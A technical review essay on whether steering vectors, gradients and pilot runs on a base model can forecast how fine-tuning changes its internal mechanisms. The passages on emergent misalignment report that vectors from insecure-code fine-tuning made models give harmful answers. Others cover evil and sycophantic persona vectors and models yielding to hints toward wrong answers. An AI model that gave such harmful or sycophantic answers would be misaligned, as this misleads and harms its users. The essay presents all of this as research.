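| Regime | Can the base model produce the behaviour? | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Yes, in ordinary use | Make it more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Rarely, but often enough to appear in many samples | Select and reinforce the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Only through a series of unlikely steps | Add search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
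| Unsupported | No | Add new information or change the model |

Supervised fine-tuning can fall outside the first regime if its demonstrations come from a stronger model or an extensive search. Reinforcement learning can stay within the first two regimes if it only rewards answers that the base model already gives. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers selected by a reward or checker, rather than on ordinary demonstrations. This comparison might show a smaller gap than Morris and colleagues found, if learning another writer's style accounts for part of what supervised training requires.

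The framework suggests sampling the base model many times, a measurement that requires no fine-tuning. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. But lucky guesses also count as successes, and a model that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time.

Li and Liu offer no unique way to estimate accessible support, and its boundary changes with the budget. Their "reweighting" refers to the probabilities of behaviours, not the strengths of mechanisms. Fine-tuning could make a rare correct answer common by building a new circuit that reliably produces it. This would count as elicitation under their definition, but the new circuit might have replaced the model's original mechanism.

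### From cost to mechanism

Some kinds of replacement are unlikely when eliciting a capability takes little information. A new mechanism for solving varied mathematics problems would probably take far more than 26 bytes to specify, unless it consisted mostly of existing parts. But reweighting, rewiring and adding a wrapper might all take little information. In the counting model, a few examples could be enough to strengthen a weak *b* counter or to make the model add one to the number of *a*'s. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL does not distinguish between mechanisms and that models with similar EDL may have very different internal representations.

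A model can also learn a new mechanism from little data if the mechanism is simple. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains an exclamation mark. A model might learn to use the mark after a few examples, even if it had never used that cue to judge reviews. EDL would not reveal the shortcut, because the test reviews contain the same pattern.

The toy model of learning facts has the same limitation. EDL per example rises because there are many separate facts to learn, not because the facts are new. With one fact instead of 100, the formula gives a peak at about two examples, so in practice teaching that fact would look like eliciting it.

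A high bit count is equally ambiguous. If the learning rate is too low, the early labels take many bits to encode even when the base model has the right mechanism. A model that learns thousands of new facts may also store and retrieve them with the recall circuit it already had. Measured in bits, this would count as teaching, even though the model would be reusing a mechanism.

### When a cost becomes a forecast

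Measuring the cost of eliciting a capability requires some training, so it is a forecast only if a small training run predicts the result of a larger one. Some published measures don't suit this purpose. For example, one measure is the share of the performance gap closed by training a few parameters, but calculating it requires the score after full fine-tuning, which a forecaster doesn't yet have.

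EDL is easier to use in this way because each small run produces its own final model. A forecaster could fine-tune on 10, 30 and 100 examples and check whether EDL per example rises or falls. However, estimates from the smallest datasets are the noisiest and the most affected by the model learning the format. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether how EDL grows with dataset size can predict the best performance a model will reach.

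*Bits That Count* reports that its capacity limits robustly predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. That is useful to a developer choosing a training method, but it concerns performance, not whether the fine-tuned model will still depend on the base model's circuit.

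## If steering works on the base model, will fine-tuning only reweight?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Activation steering leaves them unchanged and instead adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs. If one vector is enough to make a base model behave as a developer wants, it may often be true that the model already has the mechanism for that behavior and that fine-tuning will only strengthen it, but the steering result doesn't prove this.

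### How to make a steering vector

The usual method needs pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about preferring small, immediate rewards. The prompt offers a choice between (A) $100 after a week and (B) $10 now. The researcher runs the model once with B filled in as the answer and once with A, and each time records the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two recordings for prompt i, the steering vector is their average difference over N prompts:

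s = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

The subtraction removes most of what the two texts share, such as their topic, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one prompt; Braun used 250 prompts per vector. To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to that layer's activation at each generated token, where λ sets the strength.

Researchers can also train a steering vector by freezing the model's weights, starting the vector at zero and adjusting it until the model behaves as they want. This is a very restricted form of fine-tuning, so it has much in common with the measurements of elicitation cost.

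### From steering to a forecast

The argument for predicting reweighting has three steps:

1. Adding a fixed vector to the base model's activations produces the wanted behaviour.
2. The vector is the same for every input, so it can't work out the right response to each one. The base model must already have the machinery to do that.
3. Fine-tuning can produce a similar shift with a small change to the weights, so it will turn up the existing machinery instead of building something new.

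The first gap in the argument is in step 2. This step is fairly convincing for a demanding behaviour, such as solving varied mathematics problems, but weaker for a simple one, such as beginning every answer with the same word, because the vector can produce that output directly. Even when the behaviour depends on the model's own computation, a large vector may produce it by a route that the model never normally uses.

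The other gap is in step 3. Fine-tuning follows the gradients of the training loss, which may lead to a different solution from steering. For example, a steering vector that raises the counting model's answers by one would imitate the "add one" wrapper, but the model would have to learn another mechanism during fine-tuning if the gap between the two counts varied in the training data.

### Vectors taken from the fine-tuned model

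A forecaster can only use steering vectors that are available before fine-tuning. These include vectors made from the base model's activations on contrasting prompts, and its average activations on the planned training data, which some researchers inject to forecast behaviour. Many published vectors can't be used for this because researchers made them by subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

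In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used such vectors to study emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged the resulting shift in activations over 6,000 prompts, and added three times this average shift to the original models. On both safety benchmarks, all six steered models gave coherent, harmful answers more often than their fine-tuned counterparts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate on one benchmark was 0.6% after fine-tuning and 20.5% with steering.

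The effect of steering depends heavily on the vector's strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the shift at its natural size produced harmful answers to 0.3% of the same benchmark's prompts, compared with 19.8% after fine-tuning. The rate was 37.4% at 2.5 times the natural size and zero at five times, where the output was mostly incoherent. Cao and colleagues steered only some layers, while fine-tuning can affect all of them, so the natural shift may still matter. But if steering needs a larger shift than fine-tuning produced, it is not simply reproducing what fine-tuning did.

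In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned student models on data from a steered model, so they had the steering vector before fine-tuning began. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the vector. The vector predicted this internal change only because it had shaped the training data. The same thing happened with random vectors, so a shift that lines up with a steering vector is not evidence that fine-tuning reused a concept the model already had.

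### Can steering bypass the natural mechanism?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the model's normal internal state. They began with a task where they could check this, fine-tuning a language model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then edited the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that representation, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the upcoming move to the edited state. This happened 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer.

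Ordinary steering vectors looked quite different. Shih and colleagues gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, such as *dog* paired with the Spanish word for "cat", and used a vector to restore the correct behaviour. They tested English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model. Copying the activation from a prompt with correctly paired examples into the vector's layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying activations into that layer and every later one, which suggests that the vector did not work by recreating the layer's natural state.

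The successful vectors produced 82% of this larger effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. But they were 26 and 77 times the size of the natural change, and they did very little when scaled down to natural size. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how often this happens. A large vector might also activate the natural mechanism in later layers. Still, a forecaster should check whether a vector works at a realistic size before treating its success as evidence of an existing mechanism.

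### Vectors that match reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for step 2. The researchers froze all the original weights and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one steering vector per layer. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training, sampling | Before training, most likely token | Trained vectors, sampling | Full fine-tuning, sampling |
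|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning, although they were the same for every problem, so the base model must already have had most of the ability to solve these problems. For Llama, though, always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling at random achieved about 70% of the vectors' gain without any training.

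Some of the rest came from a shallow change. In Qwen, a vector in the last layer alone closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and full fine-tuning. Its main effect was to make the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's improvement. No layers follow the vector, so it can only change which words come out, and the model's existing mechanisms then continue from a better opening.

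Vectors in most other layers did better than the last-layer one, each reaching 35% to 40% accuracy on its own. But they seem to work in different ways. Sinii and colleagues followed the effect of an early vector through the network and found that it was nearly at right angles to the vectors they had trained in later layers. If many different interventions score similarly, we can't tell from a good score which one full fine-tuning would resemble. Sinii and colleagues compared the accuracy of the vectors and full fine-tuning, but not the circuits they used.

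There are also theoretical reasons to expect steering and fine-tuning to differ. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block that adds its own computation, W₂F(x), to its input x. Fine-tuning W₂ changes only the added part, while steering the block's output changes both parts together. Each method can therefore express some functions that the other can't, and combining them gave better results than either alone.

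Sinii and colleagues also transferred vectors between related models. A score of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means they didn't help.

| Model family | Base vectors in assistant | Assistant vectors in base | Base vectors in maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | Not tested |

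The first column matters most for forecasting because someone could train those vectors before the assistant existed. Assistant training seems to have preserved much of what the vectors act on, but the assistant may not rely on what was preserved. Transfer also sometimes failed badly. Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter maths model made the corresponding assistant worse, with a score of −0.34.

### Personas that survive later training

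A vector can remain effective over a much longer period of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied directions for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a persona, so the researchers described a character and asked the model what that character would do. To get each direction, they took the average activations for the persona and subtracted those for an opposite character, such as a harmless one for the evil persona.

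Vectors extracted after just 0.22% of pretraining already worked, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. But the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Traits also emerged at different times, and humour had barely emerged by the end.

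The steering effect for the evil and sycophantic personas fell mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer some answers over others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their evidence that the directions persist is stronger than their evidence for this account of what changed. The effect of steering towards evil could have fallen because DPO weakened the model's response to the evil direction, or because it added a new mechanism that counteracts that direction.

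Most of the results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Someone who had tested steering only on those checkpoints would have overestimated how well it would carry over.

Fine-tuning can also change a behaviour without undoing the mechanism behind it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. The edits persisted even in runs where the steered behaviour disappeared. The study did not test whether the steering direction still controlled the restored behaviour, so what overcame the edits remains unknown. Neither the survival of a direction nor the loss of a behaviour is enough to establish what fine-tuning did to the mechanism.

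### A direction that only works after fine-tuning

Failed steering can be misleading too. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The study compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length.

The fine-tuned model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked where the traces backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these traces and recorded each model's layer 10 activations. They chose a window from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, the steering vector was the average activation in these windows minus the average over the wider set of traces.

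Adding the base model's vector to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as the fine-tuned model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried. Apparently, the base model already had the relevant direction but learned to backtrack in response to it only during fine-tuning.

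The vector did more than directly promote the word "wait". When the researchers projected it onto the model's output vocabulary, it did not noticeably favour the words that usually mark backtracking. It also outperformed several controls, including vectors for other reasoning steps. However, adding random noise had some effect, and the researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", a rough guide to what the model is doing.

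If the interpretation is right, the outcome looks most like rewiring, because the fine-tuned model connects an old representation to a new response. In that case, it would have been wrong to predict from the failure of steering in the base model that fine-tuning would build everything from scratch. But Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and did not trace the circuit that responds to the direction. They also found that backtracking and the direction each sometimes occurred without the other, so the direction is at most one part of the mechanism.

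No one could have made this exact vector before fine-tuning, either. Its activations came from the base model, but the reasoning traces and backtrack locations came from the fine-tuned model. A forecaster would have needed another source of text containing backtracking, such as people's written working or traces from a different model.

### What does a failed vector mean?

Steering can also fail because the vector is bad. Braun tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, building on earlier work that had found large differences between them. On some questions, steering moved the model away from the intended answer, even when the average effect was positive. Braun calls these questions anti-steerable.

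One good predictor of success was whether the individual activation differences pointed in a similar direction. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional toy example, two prompts give differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.24. The second average represents neither difference well, even though both prompts may involve a working mechanism.

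Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

This makes a negative result hard to interpret. The base model may lack the mechanism, or it may represent the behaviour in a way that one direction can't capture. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. Or, as with backtracking, the model may have a useful representation but not yet respond to it. Braun's two measurements can help identify a poor vector, since both use only the activations used to build it. If the activation differences point in different directions and the activations for the two kinds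 of answer overlap, a steering failure is weak evidence about what the model contains. If both measurements look good and steering still fails, there is better evidence that some later part of the mechanism is missing.

### Steering success and actual reuse

To test whether steering can forecast this, researchers would need to steer base models, fine-tune them, and then check whether the old mechanism is still in use. Gupta and colleagues come closest to this test in a study of models that follow hints to wrong answers. They placed eight generic turns of dialogue before each question in the base model's prompt, which raised hint-following from 22% to 69% on a set of questions where an assistant model gives in to the hint. A steering vector taken from the effect of these turns, without fine-tuning, also made the base model follow hints more.

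They then fine-tuned the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed hints at least as often as an assistant trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. Earlier tests found that these eight heads predate assistant training, so this is good evidence of reuse, although a substantial minority of the switches remain unexplained.

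Gupta and colleagues also got a strong effect from a vector made by subtracting the base model's activations from an assistant's. The steered base model followed 87% of hints, compared with 78% for the assistant. That vector can't be used to make a forecast before training, because computing it requires the trained assistant. The steered model was also less accurate than the assistant, answering only 40% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79%.

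These cases fill half of the table that a forecaster would want:

| | Fine-tuning reuses the old mechanism | Fine-tuning replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works on the base model | Hint-following after assistant training | No established case |
| Steering fails on the base model | Backtracking after reasoning training, in part | No established case |

The work on mathematics and personas doesn't belong in either cell of the top row yet. Steering worked for both topics, but the researchers did not switch off the relevant mechanism after fine-tuning to test whether the model still depended on it. Emergent misalignment doesn't belong there either, because the vectors came from the fine-tuned models.

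The empty cells might mean that replacement is rare, or only that researchers have studied behaviours where they expected reuse. Either way, a forecaster who always predicted reuse would be right about both filled cells without any steering. To show that steering improves the forecast, researchers would need to find cases of replacement and show that steering fails more often in those than in cases of reuse.

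## Can the base model's gradients show which neurons will change?

Steering tests a whole behaviour at once, but several papers from 2026 try to predict which individual components or neurons will matter after fine-tuning. The motive is practical, because many methods for editing facts or removing dangerous knowledge first locate the components responsible for a task, then train only those and freeze the rest. If fine-tuning would have moved the task to other components, these methods train the wrong ones.

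### How far circuits drift

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured how much circuits move in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained all of each model's weights on a target task, while also training the model to keep its performance on a set of science questions. They extracted the target task's circuit 20 times in each of ten epochs (passes through the training data). The nodes of these circuits are single weight matrices from attention heads and MLPs, and each edge has an effect I, the change in the model's output when the researchers patch that edge. The distance between two circuits is

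distance = Σ | I_after(edge) − I_before(edge) |,

which they scale to make tasks comparable. The table gives the distance between the circuits before and after fine-tuning for six tasks in Mistral-7B, in units of 0.00001.

| Target task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | Above 70% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | Above 70% | 1.12 | 0.66 |
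| Ambiguous references | Above 70% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| True-or-false logic | Below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | Below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Grammatical agreement | Below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 |

Attention circuits changed more on tasks where the model initially scored poorly, which gives some support to the crude rule of predicting change from the base model's score. Attention circuits also changed more than MLP circuits in five of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues think that attention heads mostly carry skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, while MLPs store facts and are harder to change. The MLP distance was only 0.41 and 0.46 in two tests of factual knowledge.

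They interpret a large distance as migration, where the task moves to other components. But the distance would also be large if every edge stayed in place and its effect doubled, which would be reweighting. Some of the distance is probably noise, too. When the researchers extracted circuits from the same model using two random fifths of the data, the rank correlation between the attention edges was only 0.45 to 0.85 across these tasks. Repeating the search in an unchanged model would therefore give a distance above zero. This affects one of their more striking results, that circuits still moved when they trained only on questions the model already answered correctly. The attention distances were 0.80 to 1.06, but it is unclear how much of that was real movement.

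### Locating the components too early

Chen and colleagues tested whether the circuit from before training is a useful guide by locating 800 components important for arithmetic in Mistral-7B and training only those. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. When they varied the number of trainable components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy on arithmetic was 71% to 76% with located components and 72% to 75% with random ones.

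The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer parameters, not from choosing the right ones. Freezing components also made the circuit drift further than unrestricted training did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early circuit contains only some of the components the task will eventually need, so freezing the others hinders learning.

They argue that earlier methods looked successful because researchers mostly tested them on factual knowledge, where circuits drift less. When they trained Mistral-7B to forget hazardous biology, it failed 73.6% of the questions with located components and 71.6% with random ones. When they trained it to stop continuing repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Locating components helped more for biology, as they expected, but a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for their explanation of the earlier results.

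Chen and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect forecast would help. They fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit at the end, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. On arithmetic, this substantially improved accuracy on both the target task and the science questions. The method can't serve as a forecast because it requires completing the fine-tuning run first. The result suggests that the early circuit failed because it was out of date, rather than because choosing components never helps, although the test covers only one task.

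Chen and colleagues conclude from a comparison of three search methods that gradients partly predict the later circuit, since gradients also determine how training moves the weights. When they chose components by edge attribution patching, which uses gradients, the arithmetic circuit drifted by 1.27 during restricted training, compared with 1.42 and 1.55 for the other two methods. But accuracy was almost the same for all three (71% to 74%), and a circuit that moves little under restricted training may still differ from the one that unrestricted training would produce.

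### Extrapolating a component's importance

Three of the same researchers developed this idea into a forecasting method. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start from an importance score for each component. The kernel methods expanded the model's output around its pretrained weights, whereas this method expands the importance score. For a component with activation a, the score is

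E(θ) = (A_clean − A_corrupted) · ∂f/∂a,

where θ is the model's weights, A_clean and A_corrupted are the component's activations on the two prompts, and ∂f/∂a is how fast the output measure f changes with the activation. The forecast of E after fine-tuning has three steps:

1. Treat fine-tuning as a continuous path through the possible values of the weights. A small step Δθ changes the score by about S(θ) · Δθ, where S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights. S includes both the effect of the step on the difference between the activations and its effect on the output's sensitivity to them.
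2. Add up these changes along the whole path. Since the path is unknown before training, assume that it continues in the direction of one small step, for K times the length of that step.
3. Approximate the sum by averaging S at the two ends of the path (the trapezoidal rule).

This gives

E(θ_final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x illustrates the formula. Its activation is ax, the clean input is 1, and the corrupted input is 0. The activations therefore differ by a, the output's sensitivity to the activation is b, and the importance score is ab. If both weights start at 0.1, the small step adds 0.01 to each, and K is 50, then both weights end at 0.6 and the score rises from 0.01 to 0.36. Extrapolating from the starting gradient alone would give 0.11, but averaging the gradients at both ends gives the correct value, 0.36.

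Suppose another component has a score of 0.30 and training doesn't affect it. It is the more important of the two in the base model, but the formula correctly forecasts that it will fall to second place. If K is only 10, the first component's forecast is 0.04 and the order stays the same. The forecast therefore requires guessing both the direction of training and how far it will go.

Chen, Zhu and Wang find the direction by fine-tuning the model on 1% of the training data for one epoch, at 1% of the normal learning rate. So their forecast uses a tiny amount of training as well as the base model's gradients. They then average the forecasts for ten random values of K.

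Two papers give some support for assuming a constant direction. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that after one epoch of gradient descent, the change in the weights is exactly the negative gradient multiplied by a constant, and that this remains approximately true for longer runs. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) found that, on image datasets, the gradients in each of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those in the first. But a similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, and two runs that move the weights in similar directions overall could rank particular components quite differently.

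If the direction is constant, a forecaster could use a simpler method, which is to compute the extrapolated weights, θ + KΔθ, and calculate the importance scores in that model directly. This would avoid the trapezoidal approximation and provide a good baseline for judging whether the more complicated formula adds anything. Chen, Zhu and Wang did not include this baseline in their comparisons.

### Better training or a better forecast?

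Chen, Zhu and Wang used their forecasts to guide training at two levels. At what they call the neuron level, they scored individual weights, trained the top 20% and froze the others. At the component level, they scored whole weight matrices and gave the important ones larger LoRA adapters. They tested both on Mistral-7B.

They tested separately how well the method guided training and whether it identified the fine-tuned model's mechanism. For the second test, they fine-tuned the whole model on four tasks, such as choosing a pronoun or completing a repeated phrase, then listed the 50 most important weights or matrices. The table gives both sets of results as percentages, with overlaps shown as ranges over the four tasks.

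| Basis for choosing what to train | Arithmetic accuracy, single weights | Arithmetic accuracy, matrices | Overlap with later top 50, single weights | Overlap with later top 50, matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7 | 71.8 | | |
| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 | | |
| Scores in the base model | 55.8 | 83.5 | 20–26 | 18–24 |
| Scores after the small training run | 87.2 | 99.6 | 18–20 | 18–22 |
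| Extrapolated scores | 98.8 | 100.0 | 30–34 | 28–36 |

The training results are impressive, but they are little evidence of whether the forecast is accurate. The example arithmetic questions have seven options, so the 15.7% for full fine-tuning is close to chance, and even a random choice of weights did much better. Scores from the small training run guided training far better than scores from the base model, although they overlapped no more with the later mechanism. The accuracy and overlap figures come from different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a method can improve training without forecasting the mechanism.

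The overlap results are more relevant. For whole matrices, the extrapolated scores identified an average of 15.5 of the later top 50, compared with 10.5 for the base model's scores. The researchers also ran each predicted circuit alone and compared its output with the output of the fully fine-tuned model's circuit. The average KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 1.07 for the predicted circuits and 1.49 for the base model's circuit. These results suggest that the method anticipates some internal change, but it missed about two-thirds of the later top 50.

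*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared attribution methods within a single model and found that they agreed on 42 to 44 of the top 50 neurons. The forecast's 15.5 is low by that standard. But Li and Subramani found much less agreement between two methods of extracting circuits, so the highest overlap a forecast could reach may depend on the task and the unit of analysis. A more useful standard would be the overlap between two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, since no forecast should be expected to predict the differences between them.

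A list of 50 components may also be the wrong target. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that the top ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the estimated importance among the top thousand. An overlap score gives the fiftieth component as much weight as the first, so it mostly measures success on components that hardly matter. A good or poor score therefore may not show whether a forecast found the crucial components.

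### Choosing K with the answer in hand

The more serious problem is that the researchers used fully fine-tuned models to choose the range of K. For each task, they tried values from 0 to 100 and checked which gave the best overlap with the circuit after full fine-tuning. They did this for three of the four tasks in their overlap test. So the reported overlaps show how well the formula can fit a mechanism that is already known, not how well it would predict an unknown one.

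The pattern they found might still help with new tasks. Values of K between 10 and 80 worked well when the base model's accuracy was near zero, while the best values were between 0 and 10 when it was already fairly high. A forecaster could use the base model's accuracy to choose the range, then test the forecast on tasks that weren't used to find this pattern.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also trained a small network to predict K from Mistral-7B's activations. Its choices gave overlaps of 24% to 34% on three tasks, about as good as averaging over ten values of K. Once trained, the network doesn't need a fully fine-tuned model, but they trained it using overlaps with fully fine-tuned models. Unless they hold out whole tasks from that training, its results are not a clean test of prediction either.

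### Active neurons and neurons near the threshold

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry* (Konrad, 2026) makes a narrower forecast about which MLP neurons a short fine-tuning run will recruit. Such runs tend to concentrate their weight changes on a small pool of neurons. The method tries to identify that pool from the base model and a small set of example inputs.

The method relies on the structure of gated MLPs, which many current language models use. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, g and u, and its activation is φ(g) · u. The function φ acts as a gate, with an output near zero when g is very negative. For small changes in g and u, the activation changes by about

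φ(g) · Δu + φ′(g) · u · Δg,

where φ′(g) is the slope of the gate. The two terms correspond to two routes by which fine-tuning can recruit a neuron. On the redirect route, the neuron is already active and fine-tuning puts it to a different use. On the latent route, the neuron is almost silent but close to its threshold, so a small change in g can switch it on.

For example, one common gate function has an output of 0 and a slope of 0.5 at g = 0. At g = −10, its output and slope are both practically zero. A neuron in either state is silent, but only the one at g = 0 is easy to activate. Any method that ranks neurons only by activation size would treat the two alike. Konrad's Input Sensitivity Score (ISS) distinguishes them by combining the gate's output with its slope. He ranks neurons by the ISS multiplied by the size of the gradient.

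Konrad tested the ranking on one layer in each of two small models that had already been trained as assistants. The table shows how many of the 50 highest-ranked neurons were recruited by fine-tuning.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 19 | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ISS × gradient | 41 | 25 |
| Best method that ranks by activation size | 36 | 18 |
| Activation size alone | 28 | 14 |

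In the Gemma layer, fine-tuning recruited 398 of 9,216 neurons, so a random list of 50 would contain about two recruits. Finding 41 is far better than chance, but the best activation-based method already found 36. Accounting for neurons near the threshold added five recruits in Gemma and seven in Qwen.

The 398 neurons are the combined pool for all the tasks Konrad tested, so a neuron counts as a correct prediction if any task recruited it. This is easier than predicting which neurons one particular run will recruit. The list is also far from complete, since 41 neurons are only about 10% of the pool. And some success is almost guaranteed in a short run, because under plain gradient descent the weights with the largest gradients move furthest at first.

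This is a single-author working paper that tests one layer in each of two small models, which is too little to show whether the method works generally. Konrad suggests that auditors could use the method to list the neurons most at risk before a fine-tuning run. This seems like a plausible way to decide where to look, if the results hold in other layers and larger models.

### Which neurons change, and what they do

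Even a perfect list of recruited neurons would not show whether fine-tuning reused or replaced a mechanism, because different kinds of change can recruit the same neurons. In the counting model, reweighting, a wrapper and replacement could all recruit the same few MLP neurons.

Konrad's two routes don't correspond to reuse and replacement either. Fine-tuning can redirect an active neuron into a new circuit that makes the old one unnecessary. A neuron that is silent on the example inputs may belong to a mechanism the model already uses on other inputs, so switching it on could be reuse. A list of changed MLP neurons would also miss cases where attention heads send different information to neurons whose weights stay the same.

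Chen, Zhu and Wang's importance scores are closer to what a mechanistic forecast needs, because they concern a component's effect on the output rather than the change in its weights. But a component can become important while the old circuit remains essential, and none of these three papers checked for this by switching off the base model's circuit after fine-tuning.

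## Do small or short pilot runs predict the full run?

Chen, Zhu and Wang used a very small amount of training to find the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights. A pilot run extends this idea. The developer does a smaller or shorter version of the planned run, then examines the resulting model with the same circuit tests they will later use to check the forecast.

One kind of pilot trains a smaller model on the same data. It assumes that small and large models respond to the data in the same way, even though the small one may lack skills that the large one could reuse. The other kind trains the full-sized model on a shorter schedule. It assumes that the mechanism the model uses when the pilot stops will persist to the end of the full run, or that the forecaster can extrapolate from changes seen during the pilot.

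### Losses across a large gap in scale

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested the first assumption for pretraining. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia articles, books and selected web text, and measured every model's loss on six test sets. They checked whether the datasets best for a small model were also best for the largest one, which had 760 million parameters.

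They mostly were. Losses from models with 57 million parameters correlated closely with those from the largest models, although the small ones used about 175 times less compute. The gap in size was only about 13-fold, because the small models also trained on less text. (The paper's appendix gives 82 million parameters and an 85-fold gap for what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

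For models using about 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. According to the main text, models this small tend to predict poorly, but the appendix describes the correlation as still very strong and only slightly weaker on some tasks. I wouldn't treat 370 times as a sharp limit.

On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the largest models. Small models can therefore help forecast losses even when they are bad at the task. But a model that can only guess is unlikely to have a working mechanism for the task, so two models' losses can track each other without a shared mechanism.

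### How the learning rate can reverse a result

Developers often train all their pilots with the same settings, then tune the full run's settings to the dataset they chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that this can lead them to choose the wrong dataset. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better when the rate was slightly higher.

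A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

−η · g + ½η² · c,

where g measures how well the gradient on the training data lines up with the gradient on the held-out text, and c measures how sharply the held-out loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose that dataset A has g = 1 and c = 10, while dataset B has g = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A reduces it by 0.05 and B by 0.07. Neither dataset has changed, but the order has.

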